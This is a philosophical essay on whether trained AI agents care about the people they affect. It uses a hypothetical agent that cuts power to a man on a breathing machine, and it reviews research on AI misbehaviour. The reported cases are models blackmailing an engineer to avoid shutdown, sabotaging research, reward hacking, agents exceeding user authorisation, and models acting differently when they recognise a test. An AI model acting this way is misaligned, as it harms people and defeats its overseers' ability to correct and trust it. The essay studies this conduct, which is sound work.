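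Blaming the machine may also distract us from the people who deserve blame. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is a danger, and say that we should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. But they add that in some cases no person is at fault, and that in others a victim needs support before anyone can find the person responsible. The danger depends largely on who is doing the blaming. A patient who calls the bed manager callous may be protesting against the way it treated him. A hospital that says the same thing chose the software, could have checked it and can switch it off.

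## What would training have to produce for a system to care about people?

Even if a trained system can make moral judgments and want things for their own sake, as sceptics deny, it might still want the wrong things. Training works on a system's behaviour, and a system can treat people well for reasons that have little to do with them.

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to manage overdue accounts. The agent can read records, write to customers, agree payment plans and switch off a supply remotely. One customer, Mr. Lund, owes $410 and hasn't answered three letters. His record says that he needs a machine to breathe at night, and that it runs on mains power with no battery. The agent works out that disconnecting him will stop the machine. It judges the disconnection permissible because the bill is unpaid, and cuts him off.

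We can assume that the disconnection was wrong, as almost any moral theory implies. The agent made no mistake about the facts. For Harman, Arpaly and Miller, its blameworthiness depends on what it cared about, which we can't tell from the disconnection alone.

### Three things the agent could care about

The agent might care about its customers' interests, including Mr. Lund's interest in breathing. This is de re concern. It might instead care about doing whatever it classifies as right, which is de dicto concern. Or it might care about the approval of its graders, the people and programs that scored its answers during training. An agent that wants only approval is like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for trade.

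All three aims usually lead to the same act. If a customer writes that her wages arrive on Friday and asks for three more days to pay, waiting spares her a night without heating, the agent classifies it as right, and any grader would approve. The aims lead to different acts when the agent's classification is mistaken, or when graders approve of something that harms the customer, perhaps because they see only a polite letter and a correctly completed form.

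If an agent learned to use the word "permissible" from what its graders accepted, it can be hard to tell whether it wants to do right or wants approval, and we might doubt that its classification has anything to do with morality. Arpaly considers a similar doubt about people whose moral views are wildly false. She replies that Newton and Einstein were both theorizing about gravity, though their beliefs about it were very different, and that a slave owner and an abolitionist could argue about slavery without talking past each other.

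To test whether the agent is making moral judgments or only following rules, we could tell it that company policy allows the disconnection but that cutting off a sick man is cruel. If it treats the cruelty as a reason to doubt that the act is permissible, it is plausibly making a moral judgment, even if it judges badly. If it thinks only the wording of the policy is relevant, then by "permissible" it just means "within policy", and its wish to do only what is permissible is a wish to follow the rules.

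For the agent to care de re, Mr. Lund's need to breathe would by itself have to be a reason not to disconnect him, however the agent classified his case and whoever was checking its work. That reason would also have to carry enough weight. A good record wouldn't prove that it did, since Arpaly holds that moral worth comes from the content of a motive rather than its statistical reliability. The company could truthfully report that the agent had treated 99.9 per cent of customers well without telling us why.

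Arpaly and Schroeder also don't tell a developer which interests the system should care about. They take no position on which moral theory is true, according to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If customers' welfare is what matters, but a developer trains the agent only to want customers to be satisfied, the agent might be content to leave a customer cheerful and badly misinformed.

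### What ratings, principles and examples favour

Developers train a model on human ratings by asking people which of two answers is better. A preference model, trained to predict these ratings, then scores the model's answers. People usually prefer answers that help someone, so concern for people could raise the score. A desire for approval would also raise it, and would score higher wherever the raters were mistaken. If the reward theory of desire is right and the score counts as the system's own reward, this kind of training favours a desire for approval even more directly.

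Flattery shows the difference between pleasing people and caring about them. People often like to hear that a poor business plan is brilliant, though acting on that praise may cost them their savings. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, says that it is fine for the company's chatbot, Claude, to tell people things that are hard to hear, and that doing so is "a way of exemplifying care for the person".

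Developers can also train a model to follow written principles. A principle such as "act ethically" encourages the model to care about whatever it classifies as ethical. A principle such as "never leave anyone unable to breathe" comes closer to people's interests because it specifies something that makes an act wrong. But the model could still learn to value obeying the principle rather than people being able to breathe.

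Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. In its announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that shows "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity in handling real-world decision-making". Anthropic emphasizes handling actual decisions well, including when people disagree about morality, and it prefers good judgment to clear rules. Lawfare describes the document as "Aristotelian to its core" because it treats a person's dispositions as more basic than rules or calculations.

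This preference fits Arpaly's view that people don't have to be good at ethical theory to be good. But it doesn't settle which kind of concern Claude should have. One virtuous agent might leave Mr. Lund's power on because he needs it, and another because that is what a virtuous agent would do.

Training on examples leaves a system's motives even more uncertain. A developer can show a model thousands of transcripts in which an agent keeps a sick customer's power on, and train it to produce similar ones. Every transcript could have come from an agent that cares about the customer, one that wants to do right, or one that wants a good grade. Adding the agent's reasons to the transcripts narrows the possibilities somewhat, but a model can learn to give the right reasons without being moved by them.

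### An agent that is indifferent to Mr. Lund

Suppose the agent wants only to recover debts and to have graders approve of its work. It knows that Mr. Lund's machine will stop, but this doesn't matter to it. Harman would blame it for the disconnection, because it cared too little about Mr. Lund's life, and for believing that the disconnection was permissible. Arpaly would say that it showed moral indifference. Miller would blame it too, since the excuse he allows covers only those who care enough.

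The indifferent agent's belief that the disconnection is permissible doesn't even explain what it did. In Miller's sense, someone acts *from* moral ignorance only if she would have acted differently had she known the act was wrong. The agent would have cut Mr. Lund off anyway, unless it expected its graders to object.

Arpaly describes a similar pattern in people. She once met a Spanish nationalist who vehemently denied that Catalan is a language, apparently assuming that it would be wrong to encourage Catalan culture if Catalan were only a dialect. Arpaly thinks that if he had to give up this belief, he would soon find another dubious reason. She calls such beliefs "cover beliefs". The agent's belief about unpaid bills would also be a cover belief if, after an engineer corrected it, the agent justified the same disconnection by citing the three unanswered letters.

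Harman considers a requirement for responsibility that might excuse the agent. She imagines an idealized psychopath who knows the facts and what morality requires but has no concern for other people. Harman says she could count him as responsible, or could require that a responsible agent be capable of being moved by moral considerations. She doesn't choose, but she doubts it is clear that psychopaths aren't responsible. If she added the requirement, we would have to ask whether training had left the agent unable to care about customers or had merely failed to make it care.

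### An agent that values equal treatment too much

Now suppose the agent does care about Mr. Lund. Last winter it spent days finding him a grant, and it refuses to frighten customers like him into paying, even though scaring them would recover the money faster. But it also believes a company must treat all its debtors alike, since exceptions tend to go to people who know how to ask for them. Perhaps its developers worked so hard to prevent discrimination that it came to value equal treatment above everything. When it can't find another grant, it cuts Mr. Lund off as it would anyone else. It makes the same kind of mistake as Clark, who valued honesty above his children's teeth, but far more is at stake.

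Harman would still blame the agent. She says the Mafia killer's belief treats a man's life as "cheap", and she could say the same of the agent's belief that equal treatment justifies stopping someone's breathing. The agent's efforts last winter wouldn't change her mind. As with Huck, she can give a mixed verdict, praising the agent for finding the grant and blaming it for the disconnection.

For Arpaly, the agent's will is partly good if fairness and welfare both matter. But an agent that cared about them in the right proportions would have refused to cut Mr. Lund off, whatever it had concluded about equality, just as Deirdre refuses to follow the clever teacher. So Arpaly would probably blame this agent, though less than the indifferent one. Her usual measure of blame is awkward here because leaving a sick man's power on takes so little concern that failing to do so should reveal deep indifference,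 which doesn't fit an agent that spent days helping him.

Miller has the most reason to excuse this agent. He thinks people who care enough most clearly have an excuse in "close call" cases, where the competing considerations are almost equally important, partly because their mistaken judgment would be correct in a very similar situation. For example, someone who wrongly puts a promise to a friend ahead of helping the poor would have been right if the promise had been slightly more important. But there is no similar situation in which treating debtors alike is worth a man's life.

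If Miller adopted the limits he suggests for his excuse, he would therefore blame the agent, since a life is vastly more important than equal treatment. Without those limits, the agent might have the same excuse as Immanuel. It would have a better excuse if the disconnection had only left a customer without hot water until morning.

A lot depends on what the agent means by equal treatment. It might want the company to give the same weight to each customer's needs. But then it has misunderstood its own aim, since a week's notice means something very different to a man who needs electricity to breathe. Or it might want the company to apply the same steps to every account, whatever happens to the people concerned. Using the same steps probably doesn't matter morally in itself. If it doesn't, the agent overvalues something that isn't a genuine moral consideration, and Miller's excuse doesn't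 apply.

### An agent that follows only the moral label

A third version of the agent doesn't care about Mr. Lund but wants to avoid doing wrong. It cuts off power only after judging that doing so is permissible. If it had judged this disconnection wrong, it would have left the power on while still not caring about Mr. Lund. So it acts from moral ignorance in Miller's sense, and Rosen would probably excuse it if it had formed its moral views properly.

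Harman would not, because she counts moral beliefs only as evidence about the facts. The warning about Betsy's button mattered because it suggested that the button might hurt someone, and a favourable label might sometimes reassure an agent in a similar way. If the agent knew only that Mr. Lund used a breathing machine and that a careful reviewer had approved the disconnection, it might reasonably infer that he had a battery. But it has read that he has none, so the label can't reassure it about that.

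Arpaly would blame the agent because wanting to avoid wrongdoing isn't a way of caring about Mr. Lund. Philosophers who disagree with her and think the wish to do right is a good motive also face a problem. The agent judged the disconnection permissible, not obligatory, so a wish to do right gave it no reason to disconnect anyone. It must have had some other aim, presumably to recover the debt, and its wish to avoid wrongdoing didn't stop it from pursuing that aim.

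Arpaly's comparison of two Nazis illustrates this difference. One kills a Jew because he honestly believes it is required, and the other takes a prisoner's watch because he honestly believes it is permissible. Arpaly argues that if honest moral ignorance excuses the killer, it also excuses the thief. But someone who excuses people for their good motives, rather than their beliefs, can't treat the two alike, because the killer may have acted from a wish to do his duty, whereas the thief just wanted a watch. Like the thief, the agent didn't act from a wish to do right, so even someone who thinks that wish can excuse wrongdoing has no reason to excuse the agent on that ground.

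Miller would probably blame it too. This agent may see that Mr. Lund's breathing counts against the disconnection, in which case it has some doxastic care. But it doesn't mind whether he breathes, so it lacks conative care. Miller's defence of Clark depends on how much Clark loves his children, and the agent has nothing comparable.

A developer might still prefer this agent to the indifferent one, because it won't disconnect someone if persuaded that doing so is wrong. But a debt collector with a clever argument could also persuade it to disconnect someone it had rightly left alone.

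### What Anthropic's training experiments found

In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's earlier models did seriously wrong things to avoid being shut down. For example, a model would read in a company's emails that a man called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair, and would threaten to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out, mainly using two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

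Many of the comparisons measured how often a model gave in to temptation, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers first tried the obvious approach of training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system resists temptations very like those in the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. They then added instructions that led the model to reason more about its ethics and values while writing the transcripts, and removed those instructions before training on the transcripts.

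They also tried a dataset in which the user faces the temptation, rather than the AI system. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the system for advice. The system gives a thoughtful answer, which Claude wrote and then rewrote to fit the constitution more closely.

| What Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on | Average rate of giving in |
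|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Transcripts of resisting temptation | 15% |
| Transcripts of resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of transcripts, though it had about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since most of the benefit disappeared when Claude didn't rewrite them.

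Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for training on human feedback. This worked even less well than selecting transcripts in which the system resisted the temptation. They think the preference model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI system should behave in such situations. If so, this is a small example of what can go wrong when a system learns to seek approval from a mistaken grader.

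In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining the AI character's decisions and inner life. The researchers aren't sure whether describing the character's inner life contributed to the result, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would work.

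Another drawback of training directly on temptations was that it reduced misbehaviour on similar tests but not in a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If the electricity company trained its agent only on cases involving breathing machines, the agent might learn to spare those customers but still cut off someone who needs a refrigerator for their insulin.

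### Did the models learn to care about Kyle?

A model that declines to blackmail Kyle after learning to give advice has evidently learned more than a list of forbidden acts. Concern for people would explain this, because Kyle's interests matter for the same reasons as those of anyone a user might harm. But a wish to do right, combined with a good understanding of what is right, would also carry over to new situations. A wish for approval might too, if the model had learned what thoughtful graders like.

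The instructions that produced the best transcripts don't suggest that the models learned concern for people in particular. They told the model to admit uncertainty, be transparent, object openly to unjust rules, leave final decisions to humans, and be "deeply opposed to deception or deviating from established guidelines and regulations". They didn't mention anyone's welfare. An agent with those values might write a forceful memo about the disconnection policy and then cut off Mr. Lund because the policy allowed it. When developers can't be sure what a system cares about, they have good reason to want it to defer to people, but it can do that without caring about the customer.

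The sample of reasoning from a model trained on the advice is more mixed. It includes the points that exposing the affair could destroy Kyle's marriage, and that blackmail would violate his privacy and manipulate him with threats. These are wrong-making features that someone who cared about Kyle would mention. But the reasoning also describes blackmail as "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles", and it includes concerns about the model's own integrity and whether the model deserves trust. A decent person might think about all of these things, so we can't tell from the passage which of them would have been enough to stop the model.

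Another of their results is harder to reconcile with concern for people. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then draws less on its safety training and more on what it has read about AI systems, much of it science fiction. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

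This suggests that training had partly taught the models how a character called Claude behaves. Mr. Lund needs his machine whatever name the company gives its agent. If changing the name would make the agent more willing to cut him off, then the agent isn't holding back because of his need alone, but partly because of the character it is playing.

### Telling a model that cheating is acceptable

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it hasn't solved the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat this way on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable,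 it still learned to cheat but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this work at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's training setup, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

One possible explanation is that the model that cheated without permission acquired a disposition to do things it classified as wrong, and went on to do other such things. The model that had permission would have learned only that this kind of cheating was fine. If training works like this, systems may tend to acquire attitudes towards right and wrong as such, and not only towards the people their acts affect.

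But permission also changes the facts. Taking a neighbour's bicycle isn't theft if she has offered it, and a model doesn't deceive a programmer by exploiting tests that the programmer told it to exploit. A model that cared about not deceiving people could therefore learn different lessons from the two kinds of training without thinking about right and wrong. Separating these explanations would require changing the moral label without changing the facts. For example, an instruction might say that cheating is morally acceptable even though the programmers don't want it and will rely on the results.

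Another explanation involves neither morality nor concern for people. If an instruction already makes a model cheat, training may put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without that instruction. A separate study by Anthropic weakly supports this. Instructions that brought out a bad behaviour more strongly in training also tended to be better at preventing it afterwards, but the correlation was noisy, and in some cases the benefit shrank with longer training.

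The same study reports that Tan and colleagues (2025), who named the method "inoculation prompting", used it to teach a model only one of two traits. That explanation doesn't require either trait to be good or bad. Kutasov and colleagues observed a similar effect in reverse when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misbehaviour further. Training presumably has to change a model more if the model must learn to behave well despite an instruction to be ruthless.

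So the cheating result is compatible with dispositions tied to moral labels, but it isn't good evidence for them. It does show that what a model learns from an act can depend on how its instructions describe that act. Suppose the company trained its agent on records of past disconnections, including some as dangerous as Mr. Lund's, with a note saying that they were all acceptable. The agent might stay honest and courteous in everything else it did and still cut off his power.

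## How could one test whether an AI system cares about the people it affects?

Diana and Deirdre act alike until a clever teacher persuades them that a wrong act is right. To find out which of them an AI system resembles, researchers could do what the teacher did and change the moral verdict on an act without changing how it affects anyone. They would also have to change how an act affects someone without changing the verdict.

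### Changing the harm and the verdict separately

Suppose the electricity company's agent has to switch off a customer's supply for an hour to convert the meter to prepayment. Researchers run it on thousands of simulated accounts. In half of them the harm is grave, because the customer is asleep and depends on a breathing machine with no battery, and in the other half it is slight, because the customer only has to reset the oven clock. Each file also contains a note from an ethics adviser. Within each group, the note says in half the files that switching off the supply is morally permissible, and in the rest that it is morally forbidden. Nothing else differs, and the researchers count how often the agent refuses.

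These are invented results for two systems, P and V:

| System and harm | Refuses when told "permitted" | Refuses when told "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| P, grave harm | 92% | 95% |
| P, slight harm | 8% | 15% |
| V, grave harm | 12% | 96% |
| V, slight harm | 5% | 94% |

The difference between P's two rows shows the effect of harm. Grave harm raises refusals by 84 points when the adviser permits the act (92 − 8) and by 80 when he forbids it (95 − 15), an average of 82. The difference between the two columns shows the effect of the verdict. A prohibition raises P's refusals by 3 points under grave harm and 7 under slight harm, an average of 5. For V, harm changes refusals by 7 and 2 points, an average of 4.5, and the verdict changes them by 84 and 89, an average of 86.5.

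So P behaves like Deirdre and V like Diana. The most revealing cases combine grave harm with a note permitting it, because they put the system in the position of Harman's slaveholder, who knows what he is doing to people and believes it is permissible. P refuses in 92 of 100 such cases and V in only 12.

The averages alone can mislead. Imagine a third system, W, that refuses 95 per cent of the time when the harm is grave and the adviser forbids the act, 8 per cent when the harm is slight and he forbids it, and 5 per cent whenever he permits it. The average effects are 43.5 percentage points for harm and 46.5 for the adviser's verdict, which would suggest that W cares about both. But W would still stop the breathing machine 95 per cent of the time if the adviser permitted it.

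Some runs should have no note, since the table can't show whether V's permissions made it more willing or its prohibitions made it less willing. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used a three-way comparison of this kind in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models, for example, which of two groups of people to save, with no hint, with a short hint favouring one group, or with the same hint favouring the other. Across three sets of questions and five families of models, a hint moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In two of the sets, models often had no detectable preference without a hint, but in about 40 per cent of those cases hints moved their choices more in one direction than in the other.

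Researchers could also vary how serious the harm is. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses four levels of wrongdoing, from minor to critical, and also varies how close the observer is to the wrongdoer, from stranger to family. Researchers could vary how much the company stands to lose, too. If P protects the customer over a debt of $400 but not over one of $40,000, we learn something about how much it would take to stop P from acting on its concern, which is one of Arpaly's signs of how much someone cares.

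### Did the system believe the adviser?

Diana would also have refused if she had thought the teacher was wrong. P's 92 per cent might therefore come from a system that wants only to do right and trusts its own moral judgment over the adviser's. The test works as intended only if the note changes what the system judges permissible, so it depends on how easily models' moral judgments change.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then showed them an argument for another position. When that position was one or two steps away, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance towards it. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7 to 24 per cent. The source also made a difference, at least for older models. GPT-4o came to favour a position it hadn't originally preferred in 44 per cent of trials when the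 researchers attributed that position to the user, but in 17 per cent when they attributed it to another AI.

In a further experiment, each model argued with three copies of itself. The five more capable models gave up their original position in 41.5 per cent of trials when all three copies disagreed with them, and the two less capable models did so in 91.5 per cent. Most of the more capable models kept their position as long as one copy agreed with them. *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller effects for verdicts about who was to blame in a story. Persuasive additions to the story, such as the narrator condemning himself, reversed 10 to 12 per cent of the verdicts.

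Given these results, a note permitting someone to stop a breathing machine will seldom convince most models, because it is presumably very far from their own judgment. Few systems in the combination that matters most will then really believe the act is permissible. Researchers might do better with a harm that careful people could misjudge, such as leaving a customer without hot water until morning.

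They could also give a separate copy of the system the same file, ask it whether switching off the supply is permissible, and look only at the accounts where it says yes. They would use a separate copy because the question might prompt the copy that has to act to think about morality and change what it does. If P still protected the customer on nearly all of those accounts, it would be much harder to explain its refusals by a wish to do right.

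V's results are ambiguous too, because a system may follow the adviser without caring whether he is right. According to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80 to 88 per cent of the time, about as readily when "a few people mentioned it casually" as when an executive had imposed it. Someone who wanted to do right would surely give more weight to a considered judgment than to a casual remark. If V refused just as often after a casual remark, its 86.5 points would be evidence of conformity rather than of de dicto concern.

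### When a verdict carries news about the harm

An adviser's note, like the warning about Betsy's button, can be evidence about the harm. If the adviser permits cutting the power for an hour to a customer on a breathing machine, the adviser may know about a battery that the file doesn't mention. A system that cares only about the customer could then cut the power because it expects the customer to be safe, and we would mistake it for V.

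To remedy this, researchers can state the facts as fully as possible and ask the system, again in a separate copy, what will happen to the customer. If it predicts the same outcome whatever the adviser's note says, the note has not changed how much harm the system expects. If it becomes more optimistic when the adviser permits the act, the researchers have changed the expected harm along with the verdict.

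Many existing tests make it hard to tell whether an AI system is following a rule or avoiding harm, because the rules forbid harming people. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied what it calls a "brake", a shift in models' choices towards the option that a norm favours, but that option was nearly always the less harmful one as well. The paper therefore added scenarios in which following the rule would hurt somebody other than the agent. In the open model OLMo-3, the shift was still towards the rule-following option, by 0.123 (uncertainty range 0.101 to 0.145).

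That is some evidence that the brake works more like V than like P, since a brake that came from concern for people should have favoured the option that protected them. But the evidence comes from one model, and the new scenarios differed from the old ones in authors and length, so the size of the shift can't be compared directly between the two sets. Rules are also not the same as moral verdicts, and a person may keep to a rule in a hard case because she thinks exceptions will hurt more people in the end.

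An experiment with working agents comes closer to varying the harm alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave four models 286 tasks in a simulated environment, each with a tempting action that the user hadn't authorised. In the paper's opening example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could delete, and it deletes some of them itself. The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The researchers also compared matched tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. The agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action would cause such harm and in 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't.

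If the agents had cared much about those harms, we would expect a gap of more than three points. But the result doesn't show that they were indifferent. The harms may not have been grave, and an agent that doesn't foresee a leak of private information is in Anne's position rather than the slaveholder's. We would also need to know what the agents expected to happen before treating the result as evidence about concern. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent, but an agent can ask permission because it cares about the user or simply because it respects permission.

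### What a system says about its own values

Asking the system what it cares about would be simpler, but its answers may be a weak guide to what it chooses. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values such as benevolence, security and achievement. They then presented dilemmas based on Reddit posts, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between professed and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

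People show nearly the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that models care about nothing. But it does make a questionnaire a poor guide to how a model will choose. These choices were also only answers to multiple-choice questions about other people's lives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour "widens sharply" when models work as autonomous agents.

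A model's explanation of a particular choice may be no more reliable. Some of the hints in Blandfort and colleagues' experiments backfired, moving a model's choices significantly in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked about these cases afterwards, the models correctly identified the hint but denied that it had affected them 78 per cent of the time. So if the electricity agent says it refused because the customer needed to breathe, that is a reason to test whether his breathing made the difference, but not yet evidence that it did.

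### Copying concern and recognising a test

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing by and about people who care for others. A model can therefore write a moving account of Mr. Lund's need for air without caring about him. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini call this the facsimile problem in their roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking stable commitments.

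The roadmap distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). Arpaly similarly distinguishes right acts from acts with moral worth. Most evaluations still look at performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that these evaluations focus on whether models' judgments match people's.

Our tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent or emotional language, much as we see faces in clouds, makes the problem worse. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this tendency in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Someone grading transcripts by how caring they sound would be especially prone to it.

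The roadmap recommends testing models on cases they are unlikely to have encountered before, and changing details that should or shouldn't matter. In UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, one of its authors, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies part of this idea by testing whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after irrelevant changes. May also describes models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

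The 2×2 test needs the same precautions, because the training data probably include many stories about a decent employee who defies a heartless order, and P may have learned to continue them. To make P less likely to treat the test as such a story, the researchers could leave out words like "dying" and "helpless" and let the danger follow from dry details. The file might give only the model number of an invented device, with a manual stating that it supplies oxygen and has no battery. The researchers would first have to check that P can work out from the manual that a sick man will suffocate. If it can, but refuses only when the file says so directly, it may be reacting to the language of emergencies.

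A system may also recognise that it is in an experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the task appeared as routine work, the open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the instructions said that the task replicated Asch's experiment, it went along in 83.3 per cent of trials, sometimes giving the correct answer first and then overriding it. With invented symbols instead of lines, the figure was 39.2 per cent. Two Llama models hardly changed either way.

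Bose points out that the model may have taken the experiment's name as an instruction to conform, so this isn't clear evidence that it recognised a test from its content. Still, a system that knew the Diana and Deirdre story might act like Deirdre. A system that wants approval has an even better reason to refuse if it expects researchers to be watching for deaths. Researchers could therefore add a condition in which the agent has every reason to think that no one will review its work. They should also change the agent's name, since Kutasov and colleagues found that one model behaved worse when a story gave it a different name. If P protects the customer in all these conditions, an imitation of concern becomes a less plausible explanation, though a sufficiently thorough imitation would still pass.

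### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid some of these problems by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They look for a "direction", a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to some property of the text. They can then add the pattern to the model's numbers, which they call steering, and see how its output changes.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's internal states for whether an instruction is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. At the end of the user's instruction, the internal states grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the instruction, the states grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly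 refused could therefore group with harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second.

Steering a model towards either harmfulness or refusal could make it refuse a harmless request. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which a model normally answers with "No" if the request is harmless. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

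A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post summarising the work, objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal, so the refusal direction may only make negative words more likely. The researchers accepted that this may be true and said they don't know whether models have a deeper concept of declining a request. The objection doesn't affect the more important finding, that a model can represent harm separately from how it responds to it.

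This matters for blame because a system may refuse without registering the harm, or register it and still comply. Zhao and colleagues also report that further training could change which instructions a model accepted with little effect on its representation of their harmfulness. Such a model resembles the slaveholder more than Anne. Finding such a representation would rule out the excuse that the system didn't know, but it wouldn't show that the system cared.

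Later work supports this caution. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, distinguished harmful from harmless intent in the internal states of 12 models, mostly small ones. These included base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to refuse requests. Learning to predict what people write apparently requires a model to represent harm. Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Safety From Within*, use such internal information to build a detector of harmful content, which presumably doesn't care about anyone.

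We want to know whether the representation of harm makes the system refuse. *HARC* (2026) again finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and describes training that links them. Such a link would be a little like de re concern, because harm would lead to refusal without an intervening moral verdict. But "harmful" in these studies describes the kind of request developers want models to refuse. A model could represent that category without representing anything about what happens to Mr. Lund.

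An internal version of the 2×2 test would have to distinguish harm from wrongness. Researchers might take an account where the harm is slight, strengthen the model's representation of harm to the customer, and check that the model still judges the act permissible. If it did but now refused to carry out the act, the representation of harm would be influencing its conduct without a judgment that the act is wrong.

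Testing this may be difficult if models use the same mechanisms for both. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and other pairs that differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people checked the pairs, and 227 remained. The researchers then located attention heads that affected the models' moral answers. These components carry information from earlier words to later ones.

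These heads contributed about as much to judgments of rudeness or imprudence as to moral judgments. The ratio between their shares of the effect was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The heads also responded to phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person but nobody had done anything to judge. So in these models, the components that help produce a verdict on an act also respond to how things go for people, and changing the representation of harm could easily change the verdict too.

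Liga and colleagues found another problem. Some internal features seemed to mark moral content but mostly detected the word "morally" in the prompt. If such a feature were active whenever the electricity agent refused, someone might conclude that the agent wanted to do right, when the feature was only responding to that word in the file. Their experiments tested how models complete phrases, not how agents act, so they don't show which kind of concern motivates a model. They do show that a component needs controls like those in the 2×2 test before anyone calls it moral.

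### After a perfect result

Suppose P passes every version of the test. It protects customers when it judges that it doesn't have to, when it thinks nobody is watching, and when it has to work out the danger for itself. Researchers can also trace its refusals to a representation of what will happen to the customer. P might still protect customers only as a means to something else, such as sparing the company a lawsuit. Researchers can remove that motive by stipulating that the company is immune, and then do the same for any others they think of. They can't be sure they have ruled out every ulterior motive, but readers of *Huckleberry Finn* can't be sure of that about Huck either. After enough such tests, it would be unreasonable to insist that P must have one.

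We still wouldn't know whether P *wants* the customer to be safe. P's behaviour might be enough for a functionalist, and researchers could check separately for the learning signal that the reward theory requires, but none of these experiments would show whether P is disposed to feel anything. Another experiment can't settle which theory of desire is right, since proponents of each could accept every result and still disagree about whether to call it desire.

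An experiment also can't establish how much concern is enough. In the invented results, P switched off the supply in 8 of every 100 cases where someone needed it to breathe and the adviser had permitted the shutoff. We would think badly of a nurse who failed to keep her patient's ventilator running on 8 nights out of 100. But if P had given the patient's life as much weight as it should and still judged the shutoff permissible in those eight cases, Miller might say that its mistake wasn't a lack of concern. The refusal rate would be the same either way.

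## What does the test say about harms that AI systems have caused?

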